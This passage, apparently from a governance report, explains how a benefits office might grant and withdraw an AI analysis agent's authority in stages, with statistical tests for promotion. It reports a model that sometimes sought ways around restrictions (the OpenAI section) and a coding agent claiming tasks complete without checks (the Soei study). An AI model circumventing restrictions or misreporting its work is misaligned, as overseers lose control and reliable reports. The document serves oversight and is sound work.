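An incident involving the new claim form could unfold as follows (all details are invented). On 4 November, the office finishes auditing October's analyses and finds 11 of 50 wrong. In six of the 11, the agent treated weekly income as monthly. An analyst confirms this the same day by checking the original forms.

Many organisations would be unsure what to do after detecting an anomaly, and a participant in one of the AI 800-4 workshops said the plan for this was unclear. IMDA suggests deciding beforehand how to respond to each kind of alert. Minor alerts can wait for a scheduled review, while serious ones stop the agent until a person has investigated.

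The office pauses the cleaning job and the household flags because both use income data. Staff queries that don't involve income can continue. Managers also suspend investigations that flags have prompted since 1 September, and restart any payments that staff stopped because of those flags. The office keeps the faulty tables so it can trace the damage.

Stopping an automated system can create a new risk. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) warns that disabling an AI judge may remove a safeguard if the judge blocks unsafe outputs or identifies urgent cases. At the benefits office, the cleaning job also removes duplicate claims. If the job is stopped, someone has to remove the duplicates by hand, or the office could pay some households twice.

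The audit sample reveals a problem, but the office needs the log to find out which analyses it affected. A search of the log finds 120 analyses since 1 September that used the income column. The office corrects the incomes in a copy of each saved data version and reruns the saved code, which changes 52 results. The changed results include 14 household flags and the overpayment report published in October. Investigators had already visited five of the households, and staff had stopped payments to two.

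The published total of $400,000 was correct, which is why it matched the finance ledger. But the report also attributed 60% of overpayments to unreported income, and the correct share is 35%. The office publishes a dated correction with both figures and the reason for the change, and marks the old version as superseded instead of quietly replacing it. It also contacts everyone who received the report and asks whether they acted on the 60%. If the council has tightened its income-reporting rules, it needs to reconsider them.

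All 14 households receive a letter, including those that nobody visited. It explains in plain language what the office got wrong, how the mistake affected the household, what the office has put right, and how to complain or claim for losses. The two households that lost payments get the missing money first. Staff also remove the flags from the case files, because a later investigator or the agent could mistake an old flag for evidence.

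Wu divides the causes of an incident into a trigger, an amplifier that spreads the fault and a concealer that hides it. Here the form was the trigger. Cleaning code that ignored units spread the error to several tasks, and a data check that covered only the overall average hid it. Correcting the form alone would not protect the office from the next change of units, so the office stores a unit with every amount and checks each form separately.

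The office then repeats its impact assessment. The first assessment rated the likelihood of a cleaning error affecting many households' incomes at 3 out of 5. The office should now raise that score and keep it higher until tests show that the new controls work. One test is to put weekly incomes into a copy of the data and confirm that the check stops the cleaning job. A named manager decides whether the agent may restart and with how much authority, unless the office's rules have already reduced that authority automatically.

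## Extending and withdrawing authority in stages

When the benefits office restarts its agent after the claim-form incident, it can restore different amounts of authority for different tasks. It can let the agent answer some questions directly, check every draft the agent produces for other tasks, and keep the cleaning job on a test copy until the office has evidence that the new controls work. Each arrangement is a stage, meaning a defined amount of authority over one kind of task. A gate is the set of written conditions for moving from one stage to the next.

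Proposals to extend authority in stages are common, but some are vague about what an agent must do to advance. Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026), in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, describe four stages, from agents that only advise to agents that act more independently within audited policy limits. They want agents to advance based on demonstrated reliability, but don't specify how much is enough. Without a set threshold, a manager with a backlog can judge an agent ready to advance whatever its record.

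### Five stages for analysis work

| Stage | What the agent may do | What people do | Gate for entering | Trigger for stepping back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observing | Read past questions, definitions and code, without producing results | All the work | Managers have approved the impact assessment, and the access limits have passed their tests | The agent gets past an access limit (remove its access) |
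| Shadow running | Do the same analyses as staff, on a separate copy of the data | Do the work first, then compare results | A named manager authorises it | The agent's results reach people who might use them |
| Drafting under full review | Produce drafts | Check every draft before anyone uses it | The agent matches confirmed results often enough, and staff can explain the differences | A serious error gets past review, or reviewers catch too few seeded errors |
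| Acting with approval at critical steps | Complete routine steps and deliver results, but stop at checkpoints | Approve definitions, exclusions and changes to data | Independent re-analysis finds few errors, and staff have tested the checkpoints and practised restoring data | The agent passes a checkpoint without approval, or errors exceed the limit |
| Acting under sampled audit | Deliver results without prior approval | Re-analyse a random sample | Errors are rare, do little harm and are easy to reverse | An audit alarm, a serious error or a missed audit |

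Observing lets the office find gaps in its permissions and data descriptions before the agent produces anything. The office should hold back some past analyses at this stage so that it can later use them as tests without the risk that the agent has already read the answers.

During shadow running, staff should finish their own analysis before they see the agent's, which may otherwise influence theirs. When the two differ, someone has to find out why, because the mistake may be in the human version. The office can also run the agent on past quarters, which produces evidence faster than waiting for new ones.

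People first rely on the agent's work when it drafts analyses and a reviewer checks them in full. The reviewer is then the main protection, so the office needs to know what share of the agent's errors the reviewer catches, as well as how often the agent makes them. At the next stage, the agent can deliver routine results without anyone checking the whole analysis, as long as it stops for approval before changing a definition or dropping an unusual number of records.

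The gates should become harder to pass as people check less of an agent's work. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends that reliability requirements rise with autonomy, because a person who approves output before it takes effect can catch errors. According to the paper, this review is why coding assistants are widely used even though they are not yet fully reliable.

Human approval has to work as a check in practice. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes five tiers of autonomy, and an institution can claim tier T2 only if its approval log shows that approvals are substantive. A setting that requires approval isn't enough. By that standard, a benefits office whose reviewer approves every overpayment draft within two minutes isn't running full review, and those approvals shouldn't count towards giving the AI more authority.

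The agent's own claims shouldn't count either. Khan and Kumar K S (2026), in *Soei*, examined 45 sessions between a developer and a coding agent. The agent marked 322 to-do items as complete after editing code, but for 186 of them (57.8%) the log contained no check between the edit and the claim. The study covered only one developer, and the log couldn't include checks the developer made outside the agent. Still, if the benefits agent reports that it compared a total with the ledger, the office should look for the query that made the comparison.

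Promotion also starts a new performance record for the agent. *Can We Stop the Backtest Yet?* (2026), which covers promotion tests for financial research agents, excludes the result that triggers a promotion from the agent's performance afterwards. If an office promotes its agent after an unusually good month and counts that month in the new stage's average, it will overestimate how well the agent is doing at that stage.

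### One stage for each task

Suppose the agent runs 300 analyses a month, including 240 staff queries and 40 household flags. If 2% of the queries are wrong, one in five flagged households is flagged by mistake, and the other analyses are all correct, the overall error rate is about 4.3%. That rate might look low enough to justify more authority. If the office then extended the agent's authority across all its tasks, the agent would gain authority over flags because of its accuracy on staff queries.

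The harm from an error and the chance that somebody will notice it also depend on the task, so stages should apply to individual tasks rather than to the agent. Khan and Kumar K S likewise propose granting autonomy for one class of task at a time. The benefits office could assign its four tasks to stages as follows.

| Task | Current stage | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A: staff queries | Acting under sampled audit, for totals and record searches only | Most mistakes waste time, and staff can correct them |
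| B: cleaning and joining | Acting with approval at critical steps | The agent can write to a staging table freely, but other tasks depend on the live one |
| C: overpayment report | Drafting under full review | A wrong figure could change policy for every claimant |
| D: flagging households | Drafting under full review by an investigator | A wrong flag can do serious harm to a family |

Some tasks need to be divided further. The finance team can check the overpayment report's total against its ledger, so the total could eventually move to approval at critical steps, with a person approving only the definition. The explanation of why the total changed should stay under full review, because the office has no reliable way to measure how often such explanations are wrong. Tasks should not be divided too finely, though, because each part then produces less evidence.

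Task D is hard to test even in shadow running. If the agent flags a household that staff didn't choose, nobody investigates, so the office never learns whether the flag was right. The office can test the agent on old cases with known outcomes, but staff selected those cases, and the agent may perform differently on households that staff would have passed over. Investigating a small random sample of households would give better evidence, but it would subject families to scrutiny for the sake of a test.

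When the office moves a task to a different stage, it has to change the agent's permissions as well as its instructions. If it moves task B back to shadow running but the agent's login can still write to the staging table, an approved program could copy the agent's output into the live data.

### How the Digital Apprentice promotes a skill

Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, give unusually detailed rules for moving between stages. Their system has four tiers for each skill. At the first tier, the agent only observes. At the second, it produces drafts in a sandbox, and a person reviews all of them. At the third, its output can have outside effects once a person approves it. At the fourth, the agent works independently, and people intervene only in exceptional cases.

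The system divides an agent's outputs on one skill into windows of N consecutive outputs and calculates the correction rate for each window:

ρ(W) = outputs in W that a person had to correct ÷ all outputs in W

Moving from observing to the sandbox requires only a person's authorisation after a set number of sessions. Every later promotion has to meet these conditions:

- The correction rate is lower than it was three windows earlier: ρ(Wₜ) < ρ(Wₜ₋₃).
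- The correction rate is no higher than a fixed limit.
- If the organisation has a validated program for scoring quality, a set share of outputs in the window must reach an acceptable score.
- A person authorises the promotion, and the system records it.

For example, suppose each window holds 50 staff queries and the limit is 10%. If reviewers correct 9, 8, 6 and 4 answers in successive windows, the rate falls from 18% to 8%. The skill meets both conditions on corrections, but the agent still can't promote itself.

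The system automatically demotes a skill when the correction rate rises above a second limit, or when the inputs differ too much from what the agent has handled before. To regain the tier, the skill must meet all the conditions again and get a new authorisation. It is sensible to make a tier easier to lose than to regain, because an unnecessary demotion usually takes up staff time, while a late one can harm claimants.

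Weber and Taneja, who work for the company Pheo, didn't test these rules. Their pilot compared ways of producing advice, using 40 to 60 prompts for each, and an AI judge scored the results on six qualities. The average score rose from 0.717 to 0.957 after the system received a structured account of the professional's methods. This is some evidence about output quality, although the pilot reports no confidence intervals. It isn't evidence that the system promotes the right skills at the right time.

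### What the correction rate misses

Under the first condition, a skill can never be promoted if reviewers find nothing to correct in any window, because a correction rate of zero can't fall.

Requiring improvement causes a similar problem for skills that are already nearly perfect. Suppose reviewers correct 2% of an agent's answers on average, and the agent doesn't change. With windows of 50 answers, its correction rate would be lower than it was three windows earlier only about 35% of the time, purely by chance. A single bad window also makes promotion easier three windows later, since the agent only has to do better than it did in the bad window. The office could avoid these problems by requiring a low correction rate over several windows instead of improvement.

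More seriously, the correction rate depends on the reviewer as well as the agent. Suppose 20% of the agent's analyses are wrong and reviewers reject 5% of the correct ones. The table uses invented figures to show what happens if the share of wrong analyses that reviewers catch falls from 60% to 20%.

| | Catch rate 60% | Catch rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong analyses, as a share of all | 20% | 20% |
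| Correction rate | 16% | 8% |
| Wrong analyses, as a share of those accepted | 9.5% | 17.4% |

The agent hasn't changed, but the correction rate has halved. Under a 10% limit, the skill now qualifies for more authority just as the share of wrong results reaching users has nearly doubled. Conversely, if reviewers go from catching 20% of errors to catching 60%, the correction rate triples, and the system may demote an agent whose work is no worse. Reviewers who want to avoid the demotion then have a reason to check less carefully.

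Weber and Taneja acknowledge that a correction rate can be low because the reviewer has stopped checking. They propose monitoring reviewers' engagement and recommend periodic checks with seeded errors, but the promotion formula doesn't include the results. The quality score might reveal some of these cases if the scoring program detects errors that reviewers miss.

The office could put the catch rate into the calculation. If r is the correction rate, c the catch rate and f the share of correct analyses that reviewers reject by mistake, the estimated share of wrong analyses is:

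e = (r − f) / (c − f)

With a 60% catch rate, this gives (0.16 − 0.05) / (0.60 − 0.05) = 20%. With a 20% catch rate, it gives (0.08 − 0.05) / (0.20 − 0.05) = 20%, so the office would see that the agent hadn't improved. The estimate's accuracy depends on the quality of the seeded errors, and the estimate becomes very unstable when c is close to f. A reviewer who rejects wrong analyses barely more often than correct ones provides almost no information about the agent, so the office would need independent re-analysis.

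The formula also works poorly at the highest tier, where the agent has the most authority. People intervene there only in exceptional cases, so they see fewer outputs and correct fewer. The correction rate could fall towards zero while the error rate rises, so it would rarely trigger a demotion. At that tier, the office should calculate the rate only from audited outputs.

### Separating evidence from authority

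Good results can also lose their relevance. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, November 2026) proposes separating what an organisation knows about an agent from what it allows the agent to do.

The person or organisation that the agent acts for first sets a ceiling, which is the most authority the agent can have. The system then collects evidence, such as test results and audits, and records the conditions under which each piece holds. A piece of evidence e counts at time t only if it meets two requirements:

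Valid(e, t) and Applicable(e, Xₜ)

Here Xₜ is the current state of the agent and its surroundings. Evidence is valid if it is still authentic and up to date, and applicable if the conditions it depends on still hold. Evidence that meets both requirements supports claims about the agent, such as that it uses its tools reliably. A policy then determines how much authority those claims justify, up to the ceiling.

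A test of version 17 of an agent's software may not apply to version 18, even though it remains an accurate record of version 17. Authority can also shrink when the agent stays the same. Shajari describes a trading agent that passed its tests in normal markets. If markets become unusually volatile, the system could lower the agent's trading limits, require human approval, or allow it only to make recommendations. The agent can regain authority when there is applicable evidence again.

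After the new claim form appeared in September, the benefits office's August audits were still valid, but they no longer applied to analyses that used income. Under this proposal, the agent would lose authority over those analyses but keep it for questions such as how many claims arrived in May.

Evidence can restore an agent's authority up to the ceiling, but only the person or organisation that set the ceiling, or another authorised process, can raise the ceiling itself. The parts of the agent that plan its work or learn from experience can't rewrite the policy, the evidence decisions or the record of its authority. This matters for an agent that edits its own memory or instructions, because it may become more capable without anyone having decided to give it more authority.

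The proposal also covers work already under way. Each time the agent's authority changes, the system gives the new state a new number. Suppose the system approves and queues a trade under state 41, and then a cut in the agent's trading limit creates state 42. When the trade reaches the front of the queue, the system rejects it because the numbers don't match. The benefits office needs the same check for task B. Otherwise, a table approved on Monday could replace the live data on Wednesday, even if the office had withdrawn the agent's authority on Tuesday.

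Shajari tested a prototype in controlled scenarios with a simulated stockbroker. The tests suggest that the software can reduce and restore authority according to its rules in that setting, but they don't show that the rules would set the right level of authority in a benefits office.

Continuous authorisation can act quickly on a known change, but it also relies on someone recording what each piece of evidence depends on, and on monitoring to detect when that changes. The benefits office didn't know that the new form saved weekly income as monthly income. Unless a data check had detected the difference, the system would have treated the August audits as applicable and left the agent's authority unchanged.

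### Stepping back

Weber and Taneja use a rate to decide when to withdraw authority, so that ordinary variation doesn't move a skill back and forth between tiers. The office can reduce such movement further by setting the error rate for demotion above the one for promotion, for instance at 10% and 5%. But a rate counts all errors equally, so the office should also withdraw authority after a single serious event, such as the agent bypassing a checkpoint or a wrong flag stopping a family's payments.

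A major change should also lead to reduced authority, or at least a new test, before anything goes wrong. Khan and Kumar K S propose rerunning past tasks when the model changes and automatically demoting the agent if a measure falls below its limit. Their levels are untested, but the rule would suit the benefits office, which already keeps a set of past analyses with confirmed answers.

Missing evidence should also be a reason to withdraw authority. If the office skips its audits for two months because staff are busy, it no longer knows whether task A belongs at its current stage. It could give each stage an expiry date, after which the task moves back unless someone has completed the required checks. The agent would then keep its authority only if a manager decided to continue it.

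How much authority to withdraw depends on what the failure has cast doubt on. After the claim-form incident, the office could return income cleaning to shadow running, because the agent's output was wrong and the checks missed it. Staff queries involving income could go back to full review, while other queries continue under sampled audit. For household flags, the office could stop using the agent until the data has been corrected, then go back to having it draft flags for an investigator to check against the original forms.

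Withdrawing an agent's authority also creates more work for people. In the office's hypothetical review plan, auditing a tenth of staff queries takes eight hours a month, but reviewing all 240 would take 80. Even if the reviewer added all 24 spare hours to those eight, the office could review only 96 queries. It would have to find another reviewer or have the agent answer fewer questions. If the office hasn't planned for this, managers will be tempted to overrule the decision, or the reviewer will rush.

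Staff may also forget how to do the work. Bara (2026) warns that experienced staff may become worse at catching AI errors after months of reduced practice. The warning comes from *HAIF*, a framework for teams that combine people and AI, which hasn't been tested in the field. IMDA warns that employees may no longer know how to carry out an essential process by hand when an agent fails. The benefits office could guard against both problems by having staff clean one month's data themselves each year, which would also provide fresh results to compare with the agent's.

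### Dayos, GovTech and OpenAI

Dayos sets its IT agent's authority by type of request. The agent handles 60% of requests without an engineer and 30% with an engineer's approval, and it does not handle the other 10%. For the first 60%, the agent proposes a solution, and the employee who asked for help confirms or challenges it. A reviewer audits a selection of these cases every two weeks.

Dayos based the tiers on a risk assessment done before the agent went live, not on the agent's performance. The company says it will reconsider limited automation for some of the highest-risk requests as safeguards improve and are shown to work in real use. IMDA's account doesn't specify what evidence would be enough. It reports savings of $121,000 a year in licensing costs but gives no error rates, so it can't show that 60% is the right share.

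GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, widened access in phases. It introduced two coding agents in October 2025 and a third in April 2026, after testing them for common failures and threats. In the first phase, only GovTech employees could use the agents, and only on lower-risk systems and without the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools. Meanwhile, GovTech built central logging and a controlled route to approved tools. The second phase, which was beginning when IMDA published its account, extends access to developers in other agencies and later to contractors.

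Adding users doesn't change what an agent may do, but adding tools widens its action-space, and also its authority if it can use them without approval. GovTech also relaxed some approvals directly. To reduce the burden on people approving commands, it let users choose a sandbox where the agent can run some commands without approval each time. A benefits office could similarly let its agent try any query on a closed copy of the data while still requiring approval for changes to the live table. The extra authority is reasonable because the possible damage is limited, even if the agent is no more accurate than before.

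The pharmaceutical company MSD defines five levels of agency for its AI agents, with stricter approval for higher levels. Before enabling the higher levels, it is adding software that enforces its policies while agents run. For data analysis, this suggests that the review before an agent gets more authority should test the controls around the agent as well as its results. For example, even a highly accurate agent isn't ready to change live data if nobody can restore the old version.

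OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company withdrew and later partly restored access to a model designed to work alone for long periods. OpenAI paused the model's limited internal use after it sometimes looked for a way around restrictions when it met an obstacle. The company's tests before deployment hadn't revealed this behavior.

It then turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to retain instructions better during long tasks, and gave users a clearer view of the model's actions. It also added a monitor that can pause the work. The monitor reviews the whole sequence of actions because steps that each look acceptable may together produce something nobody would have approved. For example, a data agent could run two permitted queries whose results, when subtracted, reveal one household's debt.

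Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access for internal users. This is the company's own account, it covers only the first weeks after access returned, and the model didn't necessarily repeat the same behaviour in the replays. But the procedure is a good one for the benefits office to follow. Before the cleaning job restarts, the office can replay the September claims with the new unit checks, then let the job resume at a lower stage than before.

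### Should some authority stay with people permanently?

A permanent limit on the agent's authority would reserve certain decisions for people, however well the agent performs. The agent at the benefits office, for example, might never be allowed to stop a household's payments.

The first argument for such a ceiling is that past results show how often the agent is wrong on cases like those it has already handled, but are a much weaker guide to how it will perform after an unexpected change. Even a very low error rate leaves some families without money they are owed, while the office benefits from faster decisions. A person who looks at the case may learn something that isn't in the data, such as why a payslip is missing, and can answer to the family for the decision.

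A ceiling also helps the office take authority back, because staff who keep making these decisions stay practised at them. In some cases, the law may also impose a ceiling. Under the GDPR, a public body in the EU may need a person to take a meaningful part in a decision with serious effects, even if the AI is highly accurate.

Bank of Singapore, a subsidiary of OCBC, sets fixed limits on the agents it uses to draft memos about the sources of clients' wealth. According to IMDA, the agents can't start work on their own or make decisions about credit, risk or accepting a client, and people validate the memos. IMDA describes these limits as part of the design and mentions no plan to relax them as the agents improve.

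The argument against permanently requiring human approval is that people can't check everything. IMDA considers continuous human oversight of all agent workflows "impractical at scale", and required approval gives no protection if nobody has time to consider what they are approving. Human involvement may also make results worse, as Vaccaro and colleagues found for tasks on which the AI was better than people. A permanent rule could therefore prevent the office from reducing human error.

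A ceiling on authority may also reflect the weaknesses of current systems. Stability Solutions, a data infrastructure company, has employees check messages from outsiders before they reach its public-facing agent. The company expects this check to become unnecessary as the agent becomes safer and more reliable. Dayos also treats its highest-risk tier as open to revision.

These positions are partly compatible, because a ceiling on a few decisions doesn't require people to watch every workflow. IMDA itself recommends human approval for high-stakes and irreversible actions. In the office's hypothetical plan, investigators spend 40 hours a month reviewing 40 flags, which one employee can manage. If the agent flagged 400 households, review would take 400 hours. Keeping the ceiling would then mean investigating fewer households, and some fraud would go undetected. The remaining disagreement is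 over whether having a person consider each case justifies missing that fraud.

The office should keep a ceiling on the AI's authority to stop payments, even though this takes more staff time. The harm from a mistake is serious, the number of cases is manageable, and evidence of a mistake may arrive only after a long appeal. These reasons don't apply to task A, counting May's claims, so it needs no such ceiling. The office could review the ceiling every few years but shouldn't raise it automatically because of a performance figure. The city council should decide whether to raise it, after hearing from claimants, because the managers who would save time aren't the ones harmed when a payment is wrongly stopped.

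## How much evidence a step up needs

The benefits office's last gate requires the agent's errors to be rare. To apply it, the office has to decide how rare they must be, what counts as evidence, and how many analyses someone has to check.

### Four kinds of evidence

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines reliability as the probability that a model completes its next n tasks without failure, given a stated mix of tasks. An agent can therefore be reliable in one office and unreliable in another with a different mix. The table ranks four kinds of evidence by how well they indicate an agent's reliability on the office's own work, from weakest to strongest.

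| Evidence | What it shows about the local task | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public benchmarks | Whether a model is worth testing | The data, questions and software are different |
| Replays of past analyses with known answers | Whether the agent gets the office's own data right | It covers only questions that people have already answered |
| Shadow running | How the agent handles current questions | Nobody relies on the results yet |
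| Audited live work | How often the agent is wrong in real use | Reviewers may already have removed some errors |

A benchmark score can help the office choose a model, but it shouldn't count towards promotion.

Replays are more useful if the agent attempts each case several times. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) counts a case as a pass only if every attempt succeeds. In *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), a low-cost model succeeded in 29.6% of single attempts at a set of airline tasks, but it succeeded on all five attempts for only 8.0% of the tasks.

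*Agentic Behavior Engineering* also turns each failure in live use into a permanent test case. Experts can update or retire a case, but nobody can drop one just to get a new version released. The office would need a separate set of cases to estimate the error rate, because past failures are harder than ordinary work. Once developers have adjusted the agent until it passes every test case, a perfect score shows only that the old failures haven't returned.

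Shadow running includes questions that nobody thought to put in a test set, but it can't show how staff will use the agent once they depend on it, as audited live work can. A clean record from live work may, however, be due to the reviewer catching the agent's mistakes. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), which derives promotion rules for agents' actions, points out that a log of approved actions measures the failure rate under review, while the organisation needs the rate without review. The office can reduce this problem by auditing the agent's original output, before a reviewer corrects or rejects it.

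### The rule of three

Suppose someone checks 300 analyses and finds no serious errors. If the true rate of serious errors is p and errors are independent, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 1%. The rule of three approximates this bound as 3/n after n analyses with no serious errors.

The bound is the highest error rate still consistent with the record, which is different from the chance that the next analysis is wrong. After ten clean analyses, the bound is 25.9%, but the chance of an error in the eleventh is only about 8.3% if every error rate seemed equally likely at the start.

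A bound of 1% may still be too high. At 300 analyses a month, it allows an average of three serious errors a month. The table shows how many clean analyses the office would need for other bounds, calculated with the exact formula from *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*.

| Highest acceptable error rate | Clean analyses needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
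| 0.5% | 598 |

By default, the software described in that paper promotes an agent after ten clean approvals, which the paper itself criticises as too few. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* notes that guides for practitioners often recommend test suites of 10 to 50 cases. Suites of that size can reveal faults, but even after 50 clean results, the error rate could still be almost 6%.

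These numbers assume that the checker notices every serious error. If the checker notices only 60% of them, 300 clean results put a 1% bound on the rate of errors it would notice, so the bound on all serious errors is 1% / 0.6, or about 1.7%. If it notices only 14%, the bound is about 7%. The office therefore needs to use seeded errors to measure the share the checker notices before it can interpret a clean record.

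The bound also covers only failures that the check can detect. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) reports that all 604 engineering models it tested eventually conformed to the rules of a modelling language, which puts the failure rate below about 0.5%. But the software revised models in response to a conformance check, and only 51% passed at the first attempt. A model that conforms can still describe the wrong machine, just as a query that runs can still count the wrong payments.

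A record with a few errors can also be good enough, but it has to be longer. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests control software that learns by trial and error, calculates how many trials are needed to show with 90% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%. It takes 45 trials if none fail, 77 if one fails, 105 if two fail and 132 if three fail.

### Repeated looks

Suppose the office promotes an agent if it makes at most one error in 20 analyses. An agent with a 15% error rate has this chance of passing:

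0.85²⁰ + 20 × 0.15 × 0.85¹⁹ ≈ 0.18

If the office checks a new set of 20 every month, the agent has about a 90% chance (1 − 0.82¹²) of passing at least once in a year without improving, because it gets 12 chances to pass by luck. A manager who watches a dashboard and promotes the agent after a good month is applying the same rule without writing it down.

Requiring an unbroken run of clean results doesn't solve this if the count restarts after each error. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* calculates that an agent with a 5% error rate needs an average of 392 approvals to get 59 clean ones in a row. The paper presents this as the staff time needed for promotion. The figure also means that an agent with the error rate the office wanted to exclude will eventually pass if it can keep trying.

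The same problem arises when an office tests many tasks at once. If it tested 100 kinds of task, each with an error rate at the limit and a 5% chance of passing by luck, it would wrongly promote about five of them.

### Wald's sequential test

The statistician Abraham Wald developed a test in the 1940s that lets people look at the results after every trial. The office first chooses an error rate it would accept, such as 1%, and one it wants to exclude, such as 5%. It also chooses how much risk of a wrong decision to accept, such as a 5% risk of promoting an agent with a 5% error rate and a 10% risk of rejecting one with a 1% error rate.

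Each analysis changes a running score according to how much better the 1% rate explains the result than the 5% rate does:

- A clean analysis adds ln(0.99 / 0.95) ≈ 0.041.
- An error subtracts ln(0.05 / 0.01) ≈ 1.609.

The agent passes when the score reaches ln(0.90 / 0.05) ≈ 2.89 and fails when it falls to ln(0.10 / 0.95) ≈ −2.25. The office keeps checking while the score is between these limits.

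An agent that makes no errors passes after 71 analyses. Each error means the agent needs about 39 more error-free analyses to recover the lost points.

| Errors so far | Clean analyses needed to pass | When the latest error ends the test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71 | – |
| 1 | 110 | Never |
| 2 | 149 | Within the first 25 analyses |
| 3 | 188 | Within the first 65 analyses |

The office could instead decide in advance to check 59 analyses and require all of them to be right. This would also rule out a 5% error rate, with fewer checks. But an agent with a 1% error rate would make at least one error in 59 analyses about 45% of the time, so the office would often reject an agent it wanted. Under Wald's test, such an agent can make an early error and still pass, but the test would take about 100 analyses on average, or roughly four months if the office audits 24 staff queries a month.

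The test relies on several assumptions:

- Errors are independent, and the error rate stays the same throughout.
- The audited analyses are typical of the work the agent will do after promotion.
- The checker finds every error, and the office has defined an error in advance.
- The office sets the two rates and both limits before it sees any results.

If checkers noticed only 60% of errors, an agent with a 5% error rate would look like one with a 3% rate, and its chance of passing would rise from 5% to about a third. The test also doesn't guarantee a reliable result for error rates between the two that the office chose. An agent that is wrong 2.5% of the time has about an even chance of passing, so the office should choose an upper rate that it couldn't accept. If an agent fails, the office shouldn't repeat the test without changing anything, because three attempts would raise the risk of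 a wrong promotion from 5% to about 14%.

A newer version of the test needs no lower limit. The score starts at 1. The office multiplies it by 0.99 / 0.95 after each clean analysis and by 0.2 after each error, and promotes the agent if the score reaches 20. For an agent with a 5% error rate, the average multiplier is exactly 1:

0.95 × (0.99 / 0.95) + 0.05 × 0.2 = 1

The score therefore does not grow on average. Ville's inequality, which *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026) uses for approval decisions, implies that such a score has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however often someone checks it. With no errors, passing takes 73 analyses, only two more than under Wald's test.

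*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) presents a test of this kind for AI agents. It proves that the test matches Wald's when the multipliers are best for the two rates, and that errors don't need to be independent. But the guarantee covers only an agent whose chance of error, given the record so far, is at least 5% on every analysis, so it doesn't cover one that works perfectly for nine months and then gets half its analyses wrong.

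### Errors that share a cause

Data errors often occur together. Suppose the office's 300 clean analyses used 12 weekly versions of the cleaned data, and serious errors come only from a faulty version, which spoils every analysis that week (invented figures). The office then has 12 independent trials instead of 300, and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 22%. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that, in the worst case, ignoring even slight correlation between failures can lead to dangerously optimistic claims. The office should therefore spread its audits over many data versions and count the versions as well as the analyses.

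Having a second agent check more analyses may add less evidence than it seems to. Bhardwaj and colleagues gave 6,000 retail and financial tasks to two copies of the same model, one handing its work to the other, and scored the results with fixed rules. When at least one copy failed, both failed 90% of the time. Both failed on 36% of all tasks, compared with the 15% expected if their failures were independent.

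Part of this overlap could come from the first copy passing bad work to the second, but the overlap was also strong when the copies worked separately. Replacing one copy with a different model reduced the overlap to between 74% and 79%. These were small models that failed more than a third of the tasks, so the figures may not hold for stronger ones. The results are still a good reason not to treat agreement between two agents as confirmation.

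### Harder tasks and smaller samples

An agent's error rate can rise after promotion even if the agent doesn't change. Suppose it gets 0.5% of simple queries and 10% of difficult ones wrong. If 90% of queries are simple, its overall error rate is about 1.5%. Once staff trust it, they may ask harder questions. If half the queries are then difficult, the rate rises to about 5.3%. The office can guard against this by testing simple and difficult queries separately and promoting the agent only for the kind it has passed.

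Dividing the work like this makes the comparison fairer but leaves less evidence for each part. The table shows what the office could conclude about each of its tasks if someone checked every analysis for a month and found no serious error.

| Task | Analyses a month | Upper bound after one clean month | Time to reach a 1% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: staff queries | 240 | 1.2% | 5 to 6 weeks |
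| B: cleaning and joining | 16 | 17% | 19 months |
| C: overpayment report drafts | 4 | 53% | Over 6 years |
| D: flagged households | 40 | 7.2% | 8 months |

For task C, the office can't wait for live work to provide enough evidence. It can replay past quarters, but there are a limited number of those, and several drafts from the same quarter share the same data. *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models* (2026) makes a similar point about its own tests, in which three successes out of three were compatible with a success rate as low as 29%. It is better to keep a person checking the report's total against the ledger, which works however short the agent's record is.

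### Errors of different severity

Two errors in 100 analyses could be two misspelled district names or two families wrongly accused of fraud. A simple error count, like the one in Weber and Taneja's promotion rule, doesn't distinguish between these.

Weighting errors by severity would help, but a short record may contain none of the worst ones, so the average would still look low. The office could instead run separate tests, with a limit of perhaps 5% for minor errors and a much lower one for serious errors. A single error of the most serious kind should stop promotion, though finding none is weak evidence that none will occur.

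### Evidence after a model change

Replacing an agent's model can invalidate its long track record. Shajari argues that the agent shouldn't automatically keep its authority just because its name and login stay the same, and applies the same reasoning to changes in its memory, its learned skills or the way it divides work among other agents.

An attempted repair needs the same caution. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a bad fix can reduce reliability by any amount. In their view, the only way to become confident in a fix is to run the software for a long time without seeing a failure that the fix caused.

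The office may not have to start from zero after a model update. It can rerun past analyses with the old and new models and examine every result that differs. If the new model gets an analysis wrong, either the old model also got it wrong or the two models gave different answers. The new model's error rate therefore can't exceed the old model's rate plus the share of answers that differ.

Suppose the old record gives 95% confidence that the error rate was below 1%. If 300 replays then show no changed answers, the office can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of answers change. Together, these bounds give at least 90% confidence that the new error rate is below 2%, but only if the replays represent current work. Some changes will also come from the agent's ordinary variation between runs.

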